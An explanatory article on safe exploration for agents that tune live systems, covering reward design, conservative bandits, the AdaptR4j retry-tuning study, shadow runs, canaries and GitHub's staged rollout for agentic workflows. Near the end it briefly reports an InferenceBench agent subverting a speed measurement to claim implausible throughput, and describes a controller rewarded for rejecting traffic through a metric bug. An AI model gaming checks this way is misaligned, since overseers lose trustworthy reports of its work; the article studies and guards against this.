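# Safe exploration for AI agents that tune live production systems

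## Why trying things on a running system is risky, and what safe exploration means

Safe exploration is the study of how a learning agent can try unfamiliar actions without doing unacceptable harm while it learns. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and adjusts its later actions based on the results. Much of the research concerns robots, but some agents adjust infrastructure settings, such as how often a web service retries a failed request, how much memory a database reserves, how cold a cooling plant keeps its water, or how an operating system divides processor time. These agents often learn on a live system, one that is serving real users or equipment while the agent changes it, so a poor choice slows or breaks something that people are using.

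Operators take this risk because the best settings keep changing. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic tuning for Linux, points out that the right configuration depends on the hardware, the workload and current conditions. Keeping up by hand would require a performance engineer for every workload on every server.

### The tuning loop

Barot and Borkhatariya (2026), in *When Online Adaptation of Resilience Policies Hurts*, describe a service small enough to follow in full. It answers its users by calling a second service, which is sometimes slow and sometimes fails. Three groups of settings govern how the first service copes: how many times it retries a failed call, when a "circuit breaker" cuts off calls to a dependency that keeps failing, and how many calls may be open at once. A controller named AdaptR4j adjusts these settings while the service runs.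 Barot and Borkhatariya kept everything on one laptop and produced the faults themselves, so no real users stood to lose, but a controller on a live system would go through the same steps. Every 60 seconds:

1. The controller observes the service, reading six measurements that include response times, the error rate and throughput.
2. It chooses one complete combination of settings from a menu.
3. It applies that combination to new calls, while calls already under way finish on the old settings.
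4. It measures how the service performed and reduces the result to a single score.
5. It updates its estimate of how well that combination works in those conditions.

Most of this is ordinary operations work. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes a similar cycle of measuring the service, comparing the result with a target, working out what to change, and changing it. The learning agent adds the fifth step, which gives it a reason to make changes that aren't needed to meet a target.

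The target is usually a service-level objective (SLO), a stated level that some measure of the service should meet. AdaptR4j's SLO allows at most 5% of requests to fail and a p99 latency of at most 500 milliseconds. The p99 latency is the response time that 99% of requests do not exceed. If the service handles 2,000 requests in a minute and its p99 latency is 500 ms, at most 20 of them took longer. Engineers prefer such percentiles to averages because an average can hide a minority of slow requests. In an example from Google, a typical request takes about 50 ms, but one in twenty takes 20 times as long. Alerts based on the average would show no change over the day, even though the slow requests became much slower or faster.

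The score in step 4 is the reward, the number that the agent tries to make as large as possible over time. For AdaptR4j it is −2 in any minute when p99 latency exceeds 500 ms. In every other minute it is the following quantity, or −2 if that is higher:

u = 1 − (p99 / 500 ms) − (error rate / 0.05) − 0.5 × max(0, R − 1)

R is the factor by which retries multiply the traffic to the second service. With a p99 latency of 250 ms, 1% errors and no extra retries, the score for that minute is 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

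A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes, such as "when errors pass 3%, allow only one attempt". The baseline is the existing setting or controller. Operators judge changes against it, and the system can return to it. Here the baseline is a fixed default of three attempts with a 500 ms wait between them. A candidate is a new setting or policy under test, and a regression is a change that makes performance worse.

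Reinforcement learning methods learn a policy from rewards over a sequence of decisions. AdaptR4j uses a simpler relative, the contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. In a contextual bandit, it also sees a description of the situation before it picks. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the contextual bandit by the restriction that the action affects the reward but not the next situation. This fits choosing an advertisement for a web page, since the choice does not alter which page the next visitor opens. It fits a busy service less well, because a minute of bad settings can leave a queue that carries over into the next minute. Full reinforcement learning takes such after-effects into account, but the agent then has more to learn.

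Bayesian optimisation, common in database and operating-system tuning, builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings and uses it to pick the next setting to measure. It aims to find a good setting in few measurements, and it does not consider a sequence of situations.

### Why the agent has to try settings of unknown quality

Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence. Exploration means choosing an action whose value is uncertain, to learn that value. An agent that only exploits may settle on a mediocre setting and never discover a better one nearby. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest remedy, the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. For an agent that decides once a minute, an ε of 5% means about 72 random settings a day. Each is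 a trial action, a change the agent makes partly to learn its effect, and the rule picks it regardless of how much damage it might do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also notes that a network controller cannot deliberately overload a production network to see what happens.

Trials on a live system can harm performance quickly. In one experiment by Liargkovas and colleagues, a conventional optimiser adjusted eight Linux settings on a server running Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. Within 25 seconds, its trials raised p99 latency from 1.4 ms to between 64 and 68 ms, although each value was admissible on its own.

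The system's ordinary records can only partly replace trials, because they cover only the actions that the current policy takes. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) illustrates this with a shop that keeps ordering the same amount of stock and sells out. The owner learns that all the stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Similarly, a service that always makes three attempts per call produces no evidence about what would happen if it made only one.

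A simulator can supply the missing information as long as it matches the real system. Parikh and colleagues study what happens when the system drifts away from the data behind the simulator. If the change affects only an action that the current policy never takes, recalibrating the simulator on fresh records cannot reveal it, and over a long run the accumulated loss relative to the best fixed policy grows with the square of the running time. Trying the unused action would reveal the change, but if nothing has changed and the action really is worse, each try reduces performance. They also prove that while the simulator is still accurate, no amount of extra data improves on the policy it recommends. Exploration is therefore useful only if the system may have changed, and the operator often cannot tell whether it has without exploring.

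A staging system, a copy of the service that serves no real users, has a similar weakness. Its results are informative only to the extent that it resembles the live system, and Liargkovas and colleagues stress that whether a configuration is harmful depends on both the hardware and the workload. A staging test will catch a setting that crashes the program, but it may well miss one that fails only under Friday evening's traffic.

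### Three meanings of "safe"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) largely brought the phrase "safe exploration" into AI safety and gave the problem its own section. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) had used the phrase some months earlier, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* itself called safe exploration arguably the most studied problem on its list. It added an argument about scale. The designers of a robot helicopter can write a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too near the ground, because they know in advance the few ways it can crash. For an agent running a power grid, the list of possible failures is too long to write down, so the agent needs some general way of judging which trials are dangerous. A decade later, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes safe exploration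 as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

"Safe" has several precise meanings, which is part of the difficulty. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to express a safety requirement mathematically. For live systems, three broad meanings matter most.

The strictest definition of safe exploration is that the agent never breaks a stated limit. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) call this a hard constraint in *Safe Learning in Robotics* and write it as c ≤ 0 at every time step, where c could be the p99 latency minus 500 ms. Engineers can enforce a hard constraint on settings because the controller picks them. For example, they can cap attempts at three with a line of code. A latency limit is harder to enforce because latency also depends on traffic and on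 faults elsewhere. Similarly, limits on a robot's commands are typically hard, while limits on the state it ends up in may be softer. Google advises against requiring a service to meet an SLO all the time, because this slows innovation or leads to expensive, overcautious designs. Its engineers instead set an error budget, which is a rate at which the service may miss its objectives.

A weaker promise allows the agent to break the limit with at most a stated probability. Its strength depends on the period that the probability covers. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies the probability to a whole run: with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays inside the safe region at every step. Applying the same probability to each minute separately gives a far weaker promise. If a service meets its limit with probability 99.9% in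 any given minute, and the minutes are independent, it has only about a 24% chance of getting through a day of 1,440 minutes without a breach.

Many learning methods instead control the expected total number of breaches. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of causing 100 bad minutes in a day and otherwise causes none. Its expected total is one bad minute a day, which an operator might accept, but this average hides the fact that all the harm arrives at once. A tight enough limit on the expected total also limits the probability of a breach. As Wachi and colleagues note, the chance of any breach is never greater than the expected number of breaches, so holding the expected number to 0.05 keeps the chance at or below 5%. This limit can be stricter than necessary. The policy in the example would fail it, although its chance of a breach is only 1%.

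In databases and similar systems, this probabilistic sense is often applied through a safe set, the group of settings that a model currently predicts, with a stated confidence, will meet the safety threshold. That confidence is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an existing safe policy to keep a new policy within whatever risk the user declares acceptable. Part of its reasoning explicitly assumes that the environment does not change, but live traffic does.

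The remaining meaning compares the agent with the baseline and ignores any absolute limit. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Their rule is that, at every moment t,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the baseline would have earned,

with α = 0.1 in the company's case. The gap between the two sides works as a budget. Time spent on the baseline builds it up, and a poor trial draws it down. Some shortfall has to be allowed, because an agent that tries unknown actions cannot promise never to do worse than the baseline. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls that stricter condition desirable in principle and impossible to achieve.

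Under AdaptR4j's reward formula, the same trial can fail one of these standards and pass another. Suppose the baseline runs at a p99 latency of 200 ms with no errors, which earns 0.6 a minute, and α is 0.1. Each baseline minute then adds 0.06 to the budget. After 59 baseline minutes, the agent tries a candidate for one minute, and p99 latency reaches 510 ms. The trial breaks the hard limit, but it passes the comparison with the baseline because its reward of −2 takes 2.54 out of a budget of 3.54.

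Suppose instead that the agent waits 50 minutes and then runs a candidate at 480 ms for ten minutes. The hard limit holds throughout, but each minute of the trial the agent earns 0.04 and its budget shrinks by 0.5, so in the seventh minute it falls below its 90% minimum. Neither trial can show whether the probabilistic promise holds, because a single breach is compatible with a 5% daily risk of breaches, and checking that figure would take many days of records.

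### Four protections and the stage each one covers

Operators have four main ways to reduce the harm from trial actions, and they apply at different points in a trial.

Before deployment, a shadow run tests a candidate without affecting the live system by giving it real inputs and discarding its outputs. Counterfactual evaluation, also done before deployment, uses logs or a model to estimate what the candidate would have achieved.

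During the trial, restrictions protect the system. A canary exposes only a small share of traffic or machines to the candidate change, and other limits confine the agent to a safe set or cap the size of each change. Amodei and colleagues describe the same idea for a quadcopter, which can experiment freely while it is high enough for someone to rescue it.

After a trial, rollback can return the system to an earlier recorded state or setting. It limits how long a bad trial lasts if someone or something notices the regression, but it can't recover requests that have already failed. It can also come too late to restore the service. If a bad setting lets a backlog build up, timeouts and retries may keep the service overloaded even after the old setting is restored. Engineers call this self-sustaining overload a metastable failure.

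## Retry and circuit-breaker settings: a learner that did worse than the default

AdaptR4j, the controller whose tuning loop the previous section followed, shows what can happen when an agent tries settings freely, and how much a few restrictions help. Barot and Borkhatariya published it in 2026 and reported two failures of their own. First, faulty measurements made the service look excellent while it failed almost all of its users. Later, the first version of the learner did worse than the default settings.

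### Circuit breakers, retries and bulkheads

AdaptR4j adjusts three mechanisms from Resilience4j, a fault-tolerance library for Java programs.

The baseline makes three attempts, 500 ms apart, matching the defaults listed on the *Retry* page of Resilience4j's documentation. Retries help when errors are temporary. If 30% of calls fail independently, three attempts cut the share of failed requests to 2.7%. But retries also send extra traffic to a dependency that may already be overloaded, and in bad cases that traffic keeps the overload going.

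Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* describes a circuit breaker that normally stays closed, letting calls through while it records their outcomes. When the failure rate reaches a threshold, by default 50% of the last 100 calls, the breaker opens and rejects every call immediately. After a wait, by default 60 seconds, it lets a few test calls through, then closes or reopens depending on how many fail. A separate threshold for slow calls can open the breaker even if no calls fail.

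A bulkhead limits how many calls can run at once. Resilience4j's *Bulkhead* sets this limit to 25 by default and rejects calls beyond it.

Badly chosen values can do more damage than the original fault. Suppose the dependency fails 30% of calls and the breaker's threshold is a 20% failure rate. The breaker opens and rejects every call for its waiting period, then opens again because about 30% of the test calls fail. With a 50% threshold, it would mostly stay closed, and with up to three attempts per request, about 97% of requests would succeed.

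### Free exploration over 30 configurations

Each minute, the first version of AdaptR4j chose one of 30 "policies", Barot and Borkhatariya's term for complete configurations of the three mechanisms. One policy is the default, which opens its breaker at a 50% failure rate and allows 40 calls at once.

LinUCB, a bandit algorithm, chose the configuration. For each configuration, it predicts the reward as a weighted sum of the controller's six measurements and adds a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the configuration with the highest total. Configurations with little data get a large bonus, so the algorithm eventually tries them, regardless of how they might affect users.

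This version already had some protection. The controller spent its first five minutes in shadow mode, observing without changing anything. It froze the configuration whenever retries exceeded twice the request rate. After three minutes of rewards below −1, it rolled back to the best configuration seen so far.

Barot and Borkhatariya tested it with 50 simulated users in five fault scenarios (S1 to S5). Each run lasted 80 minutes. S3 is a sanity check, and no configuration can win it because the dependency always takes 500 ms to answer. In three of the other four scenarios, the learner earned less than the fixed default.

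A separate sweep that applied each configuration for two minutes shows why the learner did worse than the default. Of the 30 configurations, 16 let more than half of all requests fail in at least one scenario. Strict circuit breakers caused the failures in every case, and the learner kept returning to them as it explored. Rollback could do little about this because it triggered only after three bad minutes, and each trial lasted one minute.

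How badly the learner lost depends partly on the scoring. The original reward subtracted one point for every 5 percentage points of error rate, with no lower limit, so a minute in which the breaker rejected everything scored about −20. A few such minutes outweighed everything else in the average. When Barot and Borkhatariya re-scored the same runs with a floor of −2, the learner scored higher than the default in all four winnable scenarios. The share of failed user requests, which doesn't depend on the formula, was higher for the learner than for the default in S2 (9.4% against 1.0%) and S5 (8.5% against zero), and about a third for both in S4.

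### A smaller menu, a resting rule and a bounded reward

Barot and Borkhatariya then made three changes:

- **A safe menu.** They kept only configurations whose breaker opens at a failure rate of 45% or more and treats a call as slow only if it takes longer than the 500 ms latency target. This left 14 of the 30. An operator can apply the rule by reading the settings, without trying any of them.
- **A resting rule.** If a configuration's recent average reward falls more than 1.0 below that of the best one, the agent leaves it alone for 30 minutes. After that the agent may test it again, in case the fault has changed.
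- **A bounded reward.** No minute can score below −2, so one disastrous trial no longer dominates an average. This is the formula in the previous section.

The table gives the average reward per minute, followed by the share of user requests that failed. A request counts as failed if it returns a server error or takes more than one second.

| Scenario | State of the dependency | Default | First version | With safeguards | Best fixed configuration |
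|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50 ms, 4% errors | −2.00 / 0.1% | +0.44 / 0.3% | +0.26 / 0.1% | +0.52 / 0.0% |
| S2 | 200 ms, 10% errors | −2.00 / 1.0% | −1.86 / 9.4% | −1.82 / 5.8% | −1.44 / 9.4% |
| S3 | 500 ms, no errors | −2.00 / 0.0% | −2.00 / 10.6% | −2.00 / 0.8% | −2.00 / 0.0% |
| S4 | no delay, 30% errors | −2.00 / 32.5% | −0.85 / 31.4% | −0.32 / 9.4% | +0.25 / 2.6% |
| S5 | 0 or 500 ms, alternating every 5 minutes | −0.84 / 0.0% | −0.76 / 8.5% | −0.45 / 2.3% | −0.76 / 0.0% |

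With the safeguards, AdaptR4j scored higher than the default in all four winnable scenarios, and its scores were nearly identical across the three runs of each. Users also saw fewer failures in every scenario than they did under the first version. The clearest drop was in S4, from 31.4% to 9.4%.

In S1, however, the first version scored higher. It happened to try only five configurations before settling on a good one, whereas the safer version tried all 14 and settled nine minutes later. From minute 40, the safer version matched the best fixed configuration exactly, but the search had lowered its average. Barot and Borkhatariya say the search takes up 15 to 20 minutes of each run, and suggest starting the learner with the default's known reward or with results from offline tests.

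S5 is the best argument for adapting at all, because AdaptR4j beat the fixed configuration that had scored best in a sweep. No single configuration suits both a fast and a slow dependency. The comparison slightly favors AdaptR4j, though. The sweep tested each configuration for only two minutes, while the latency changed every five, so a configuration's score depended on which phase it was tested in. Another fixed configuration might have done better over the full 80 minutes.

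### Higher reward, more failed requests

The default had fewer failures than the safeguarded learner in S2 (1.0% against 5.8%) and S5 (none against 2.3%), but it earned a lower reward in both because of how the reward formula treats latency.

In S1, 4% of calls fail on the first attempt, and the default waits 500 ms before trying again. More than 1% of requests therefore take over half a second, which puts p99 latency above the target and the score at −2, although nearly every request succeeds. A minute in which every request succeeds but p99 latency is 510 ms scores −2. The agent learns to prefer a minute in which one request in ten fails but p99 latency is 400 ms, because with no extra retries that minute scores 1 − 0.8 − 2 = −1.8.

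Once latency has passed the target, further failures do not lower the score. All the S3 scores are −2.00, even though the share of failed requests ranges from zero to 10.6%. The floor that keeps single trials from dominating the average also gives a slow minute the same score as a minute of total outage. Barot and Borkhatariya acknowledge that their reward scores fast partial failure above slow success, and say that this trade-off should be adjustable for each service.

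### Why the safeguards get the credit

A much simpler learner, UCB1, did about as well as AdaptR4j once it had the safe menu. UCB1 is a standard bandit algorithm that keeps an average reward for each configuration and ignores the state of the service. It scored +0.05 in S1, −1.82 in S2, −0.53 in S4 and −0.60 in S5. AdaptR4j's scores were higher by at most 0.21, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Moving UCB1 from the full menu to the safe one raised its S1 score from −0.35 to +0.05. Removing the six measurements from AdaptR4j made it slightly worse in S1 and better in S4. Barot and Borkhatariya conclude that the safeguards produced most of the improvement and that contextual learning contributed little that they could detect.

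That conclusion is plausible but based on little data. Each baseline ran only once per scenario, and rewards varied a lot from minute to minute, so a real advantage for the contextual learner could have gone unnoticed. The menu and the resting rule both changed between the first and final versions, so their separate effects are unknown.

Barot and Borkhatariya derived the menu rule from the same sweeps on which they evaluated it, so it was bound to do well there. It removes 16 configurations, the same number that had failed most requests in at least one scenario. They say it is an open question whether 45% is the right threshold for another service. All their runs used one laptop, one workload and artificial faults. They have not yet repeated their tests of network delay and more complex call patterns with the safeguards in place.

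### Excellent metrics while 94.5% of requests failed

The measurements described so far come from a corrected test set-up. The original set-up gave average rewards of +0.72 in S1 and +0.81 in S2, error rates of about 0.1%, and p99 latencies 9 to 12 times lower than the default's. Barot and Borkhatariya then compared the controller's figures with those of the load generator, the program that simulates users. The load generator had recorded failures for 94.5% of requests in S1 and 97.4% in S2.

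The menu expressed breaker thresholds as fractions, so 0.50 meant half of all calls failing, but the library reads them as percentages. Every breaker was therefore 100 times too strict, with a threshold between 0.2% and 0.8%, and opened on the first error. The only configuration that served users well came from a comparison method that happened to send its threshold as 90.0.

The second bug hid the consequences because the controller measured latency and errors on the call to the dependency, inside the layers that reject calls. Calls rejected by an open breaker never reached that point, so they weren't counted as errors, but they still entered the latency figures with durations near zero, which lowered p99 latency. The reward was therefore highest for the configurations that rejected the most traffic, and the agent learned to choose them.

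Limiting trials would not have helped here if the limit relied on the same figures. By the controller's numbers, the service comfortably met its SLO, so an agent restricted to settings that "meet the SLO" would have kept rejecting nearly everyone. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the operations handbook mentioned earlier, describes a milder form of this problem and warns that failed requests can return very quickly, so including them in overall latency gives misleading results.

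Barot and Borkhatariya now apply four checks:

1. Measure at the outermost layer, where the user's request arrives, and count every exception as an error, including the library's own rejections.
2. Compare the controller's figures with the load generator's automatically in every run.
3. After each change, read the active settings back from the library.
4. Treat results that look too good as a bug until someone has explained them.

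The third check would have exposed the wrong thresholds immediately. The second check needs some adjustment on a live system, which has real users instead of a load generator. An operator could use what Google calls black-box monitoring, which tests the service from outside, as a user would see it.

The fourth check is simple arithmetic. In S2 the controller's average p99 latency was 106 ms, even though the dependency took 200 ms to answer. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents tune the software that serves a language model, describes a more extreme case. A server reported producing 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second because the agent's submission had subverted the speed measurement. The server still passed the benchmark's quality check, with 122 correct answers where it needed 121.6. A second metric is a weak safeguard if it can look acceptable while the first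 is wrong.

After the repairs, the controller's error rate and the users' failure rate differed by about 0.1 percentage points on average in validation runs. A larger gap remained in S2, where the controller recorded 3.6% errors and users saw 6.0% failures. Part of this gap may arise because the load generator also counts responses slower than a second as failures.

### Giving the agent a budget for bad trials

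The resting rule keeps the agent from returning too soon to a poor configuration, but it does not limit the total loss. Conservative bandits limit that loss by following Wu and colleagues' rule that the agent's total reward must never fall below (1 − α) times the baseline's.

Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round and α is 0.1. After 100 baseline rounds, the agent has earned 100 and the rule requires 90. Each trial that earns 0 raises the requirement by 0.9. After 11 such trials the requirement is 99.9, which the agent still meets. A twelfth would raise it to 100.8 and break the rule.

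Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses pessimistic estimates because nobody knows in advance what a trial will earn. In each round, an ordinary bandit algorithm proposes an action, and Conservative UCB calculates the lowest total consistent with the data so far if the agent takes it. If that total satisfies the rule, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it plays the baseline, and the budget grows. Conservative UCB counts an untried action as worth zero, so in the example the agent could make its first trial after nine baseline rounds, when the lowest total would be 9, exactly the required 0.9 × 10.

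This caution has a price, which Wu and colleagues measure as regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. With K alternatives and n rounds, their bound is of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and L grows very slowly with n. An unrestricted algorithm already pays the first term. The second is the cost of the safety rule. Halving α doubles it, but it hardly grows with time, so in a long run it becomes a small part of the total. The obvious alternative, playing only the baseline until the budget could cover any later loss, multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can escape a penalty of roughly this kind.

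The agent may hardly explore. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, simulated a learner that is unsure of both the baseline's reward and the candidate's. A simple test compares the worst plausible value of the candidate with the best plausible value of the baseline. With α at 0.05, this test sent the learner back to the baseline in 88.2% of rounds. Much of the uncertainty affects both estimates in the same direction, so Cheng's method bounds the difference between them directly. This cut the figure to 19.4%, and reassessing all past decisions as new data arrived cut it to 0.5%.

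Those figures depend on having varied past data. Operators more often have records of only the default, and with only those records even the best version fell back on the baseline in 12.1% of rounds. Unrestricted LinUCB broke the rule in 16.4% of runs, while none of the restricted versions broke it. Cheng's simulations keep the relation between settings and reward fixed, but that relation changes in a service whose faults come and go.

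Because Wu and colleagues' rule constrains only the total, it also permits 11 worthless trials in a row, which on a live system could mean 11 minutes of outage. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) instead requires the expected reward of every action to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. The agent starts with small random variations on the baseline action and moves further away only when its estimates are good enough. This suits a numerical setting such as a waiting time, which an agent can change by a few milliseconds. It suits a fixed set of configurations less well, because there may be none close to the default.

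Both rules concern expected reward, so an unlucky run can still fall short. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out that, when trials have lasting effects, even the baseline's total reward over a limited period may differ considerably from its long-run average. A backlog from a bad trial would also lower the reward from the next few baseline minutes, which the agent needs to rebuild its budget.

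Barot and Borkhatariya describe their resting rule as a simple form of conservative exploration. Applying the full rule to AdaptR4j would take more than adding a budget, because Wu and colleagues assume average rewards between 0 and 1. In S2 the default earns −2 every minute. A rule requiring at least 90% of the default's reward would set the threshold at −1.8 per minute, so the default itself would violate it. Adding 2 to every score fixes this, but the default then earns zero and the rule requires only a total of at least zero. The agent could spend the whole run on a configuration that rejects every request, which also earns zero, even though the default was serving 99% of requests successfully.

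## Shadow runs and small live trials: GitHub's rollout steps for agents

AdaptR4j went straight from watching its service to trying configurations on all user requests. An operator can put more steps between watching and acting. The code-hosting company GitHub recommends a sequence of such steps for Agentic Workflows, which it opened for public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). In an agentic workflow, an AI agent starts work when something happens in a software project, such as a user reporting a bug. It might label the report, comment on it or propose a change to the code. These agents don't adjust a running service directly, but an agent that does could follow the same steps.

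The agent has read-only permission by default. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes how the agent requests a change and a separate component with its own permissions carries it out. This lets an operator preview a write or send it somewhere harmless while the agent runs exactly as it would in production.

### From reports to direct writes

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends four steps:

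1. In report-only mode, the agent reports what it finds and people decide what to do. This tests whether its analysis is useful.
2. With staged writes, the agent does all its work on a real event, but the platform skips each write and shows a preview of it. This tests the agent's decisions.
3. In shadow evaluation, the agent's writes really happen, but in a non-production target such as a spare repository (a project's store of files and history). This tests whether the writes work.
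4. With direct writes, the agent changes the live project.

Steps 2 and 3 are both shadow runs in the broad sense, but they aren't interchangeable. Suppose two users report the same fault within seconds of each other, and each report starts a separate run. Both runs find no existing repair task and propose to open one. Each preview looks sensible on its own, but if the runs wrote to a spare repository, two identical tasks would appear there. GitHub recommends shadow evaluation for such problems, and for checking permissions and writes across repositories.

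AdaptR4j's mix-up between fractions and percentages shows the same difference. A preview reading "failure threshold: 0.50" would have looked right, but the breaker would have opened on the first error in a spare copy of the service. But a successful write isn't evidence that the decision behind it was good, so shadow evaluation can't replace reviewing previews.

An operator can also stage only some kinds of writes. In an example from GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the agent posts real comments but only previews its code changes. This is a small live trial, limited by type of action rather than by share of users.

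### How a shadow run works

Shadow runs of other systems follow the same general procedure:

1. Copy each real input as it arrives.
2. Run the candidate on the copy while the baseline handles the original.
3. Divert the candidate's writes to a preview, a spare target or a stand-in that returns prepared replies.
4. Discard the candidate's response, so that the user receives only the baseline's.
5. Compare the records of the two.

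For web requests, engineers call the copying step traffic mirroring. Istio, a program that routes traffic between services, can mirror all requests or a chosen percentage. It sends the copies separately from the user's request, so the user doesn't wait for the candidate, and it discards the candidate's responses. Istio doesn't stop the candidate from writing to the production database, and the operator must arrange separately to record what the candidate did.

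*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) applies the procedure to a group of language-model agents. When its software proposes a new way of dividing the work, both the old and new arrangements process the next five tasks, but users see only the old arrangement's answers. A language model judges whether each arrangement succeeded, and the software also compares completion times. The number of model calls doubles during the test. Five tasks is a small sample, since an arrangement that fails one task in five would still have about a 33% chance of completing all five.

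Shadow runs catch faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots, first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode. In each experimental run, the shadow stage caught 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 more cases of behavior drifting from policy. The sandbox had revealed none of the unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing.

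### Comparing decisions that never take effect

GitHub's *CorrectionOps* uses the labelling of bug reports to show how to compare an agent's predictions with what people later decided. Each prediction is saved when the agent makes it, together with the version of the agent's instructions. The record must also show who made each later edit, because a label that another program added is weak evidence of the right answer.

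This works well for labels because the right label is the same whether or not the agent applied its own. The result of a tuning decision depends on the action, so the comparison is much less informative. Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing*, describe a case at eBay, where a new policy was to choose which company delivers the text messages that users need to log in. In shadow mode, the policy recommended a provider for each live request while the existing system went on choosing. In one of the paper's three sample records, the two systems agreed. In the other two, the new policy recommended provider B, but the existing system used provider A, whose service was degraded, and the request failed.

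Those records show that the policy detected A's trouble, but not that B would have delivered the messages, since nobody sent them through B. A shadow run can therefore show how often a tuning agent's choices differ from the baseline's, whether the agent proposes forbidden settings, and whether it crashes or answers too late. Engineers at eBay checked that the policy never recommended a provider that had exhausted its quota or had an open circuit breaker. A shadow run doesn't show what reward the agent's choices would have earned, though the operator may be able to estimate it from logs or, for a database, try the change on a test copy.

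### A retry policy whose extra load never appears

The missing result matters most when the candidate's actions change the conditions it works in. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and makes one attempt at each, and its dependency fails 30% of calls. The candidate would allow up to three attempts. Every request needs one attempt, 30% need another, and 9% need one more after that. The average is

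1 + 0.3 + 0.3² = 1.39 attempts per request,

so the dependency would receive 1,390 calls a second, an increase of 39%. A shadow run on recorded responses never creates this increase. The candidate reads the recorded failures and logs the retries it would have made, but the dependency receives none of them. If an analyst assumes that each retry would also fail 30% of the time, the candidate appears to cut failed requests to the 2.7% calculated in the previous section.

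The estimate is right if the dependency can handle 1,390 calls a second. Suppose it can handle only 1,200, and the overload pushes its failure rate to 60%. The average then rises to 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² = 1.96 attempts per request, and 22% of requests fail even after three attempts. The resulting load of nearly 2,000 calls a second may raise the failure rate further.

If the operator let the shadow candidate call the real dependency, its calls would add to the baseline's 1,000 a second, for a total of 2,390. That load could cause an outage that neither policy would have caused alone.

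Sundar and Morabia's router had a related weakness. If it moved traffic off a struggling provider and then back too soon, the provider could fail again. After the router went live, an incident review identified a risk of such swings, and the team raised the score advantage required for switching providers from 2.0 to 3.5. A shadow run can't reproduce the swings because its recommendations move no traffic.

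### Leaked writes and shared services

GitHub's staged mode blocks all built-in kinds of write. For writes that a team adds itself, such as sending a chat message, the platform only signals to the custom code that staged mode is on. The code must check for this signal and skip the real operation, or the message will be sent during the preview.

Some requests have side effects that few people would think of as writes. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing platform for Meta's recommendation system. Before engineers release a change, the platform replays recently recorded user requests through the old and new versions. Users never see the results, but some of the replayed requests trigger calls to services that real users also depend on. In one case, replayed requests made an outdated model appear to be still in use, which delayed its removal. Replayed requests can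 also inflate the traffic figures that trigger alerts or automatic scaling.

Some failures were more serious. One replay repeatedly triggered a rare timeout bug in a shared ranking service, and the service's workers (running copies of the program) began crashing and restarting. In another test, a faulty candidate sent badly shaped data to a shared prediction service, and the affected workers could not serve anyone until they restarted. Nadgowda and colleagues point out that limiting a test to a small share of traffic gives little protection against such faults, because one bad request can disable a worker and a test may reach many workers.

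Meta now uses three protections, depending on the service:

- Where a faithful copy is affordable, test traffic goes to the copy. The copies of one ranking service need less than 1% of its capacity and handle billions of replayed requests a day. Over 90 days their workers stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the workers that serve users. Many of those stops were repeats of the same crash.
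- Where the service must stay shared, monitors watch its health and cancel a test after repeated violations. In three months they cancelled about 5% of one service's experiments. The median delay between the first detected violation and cancellation was about one minute for crashing workers and two minutes for malformed requests.
- Because a single request can do its damage well within that minute, the platform also sends some test traffic to one fixed group of workers and keeps it away from the rest.

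In the 81 days after all three protections were in place, faults continued to occur, but by Meta's measure they consumed no resources. Nadgowda and colleagues do not claim that the protections made faults rarer, and they note that these results come mainly from one family of services.

### What a canary adds

A canary can show results that a shadow run can't, because the candidate's actions take effect. When Netflix moved to GraphQL, a language for requesting data, its engineers could replay requests that return the same answer every time. Replay could not test requests that have further effects when repeated, or behavior such as caching, so they used canaries and larger user experiments for those.

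Netflix made the same choice for its catalogue data after corrupted data stopped some titles from playing. sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), a summary of the company's account, explains that mirrored traffic could test the catalogue service but not the whole process of starting a film, which involves many other services. The canary therefore uses real viewers, and Netflix's *The Data Canary* (2026) gives the rate at which they start playing something as its main measure. Corrupted data can stop viewers from watching without causing an error in the catalogue service.

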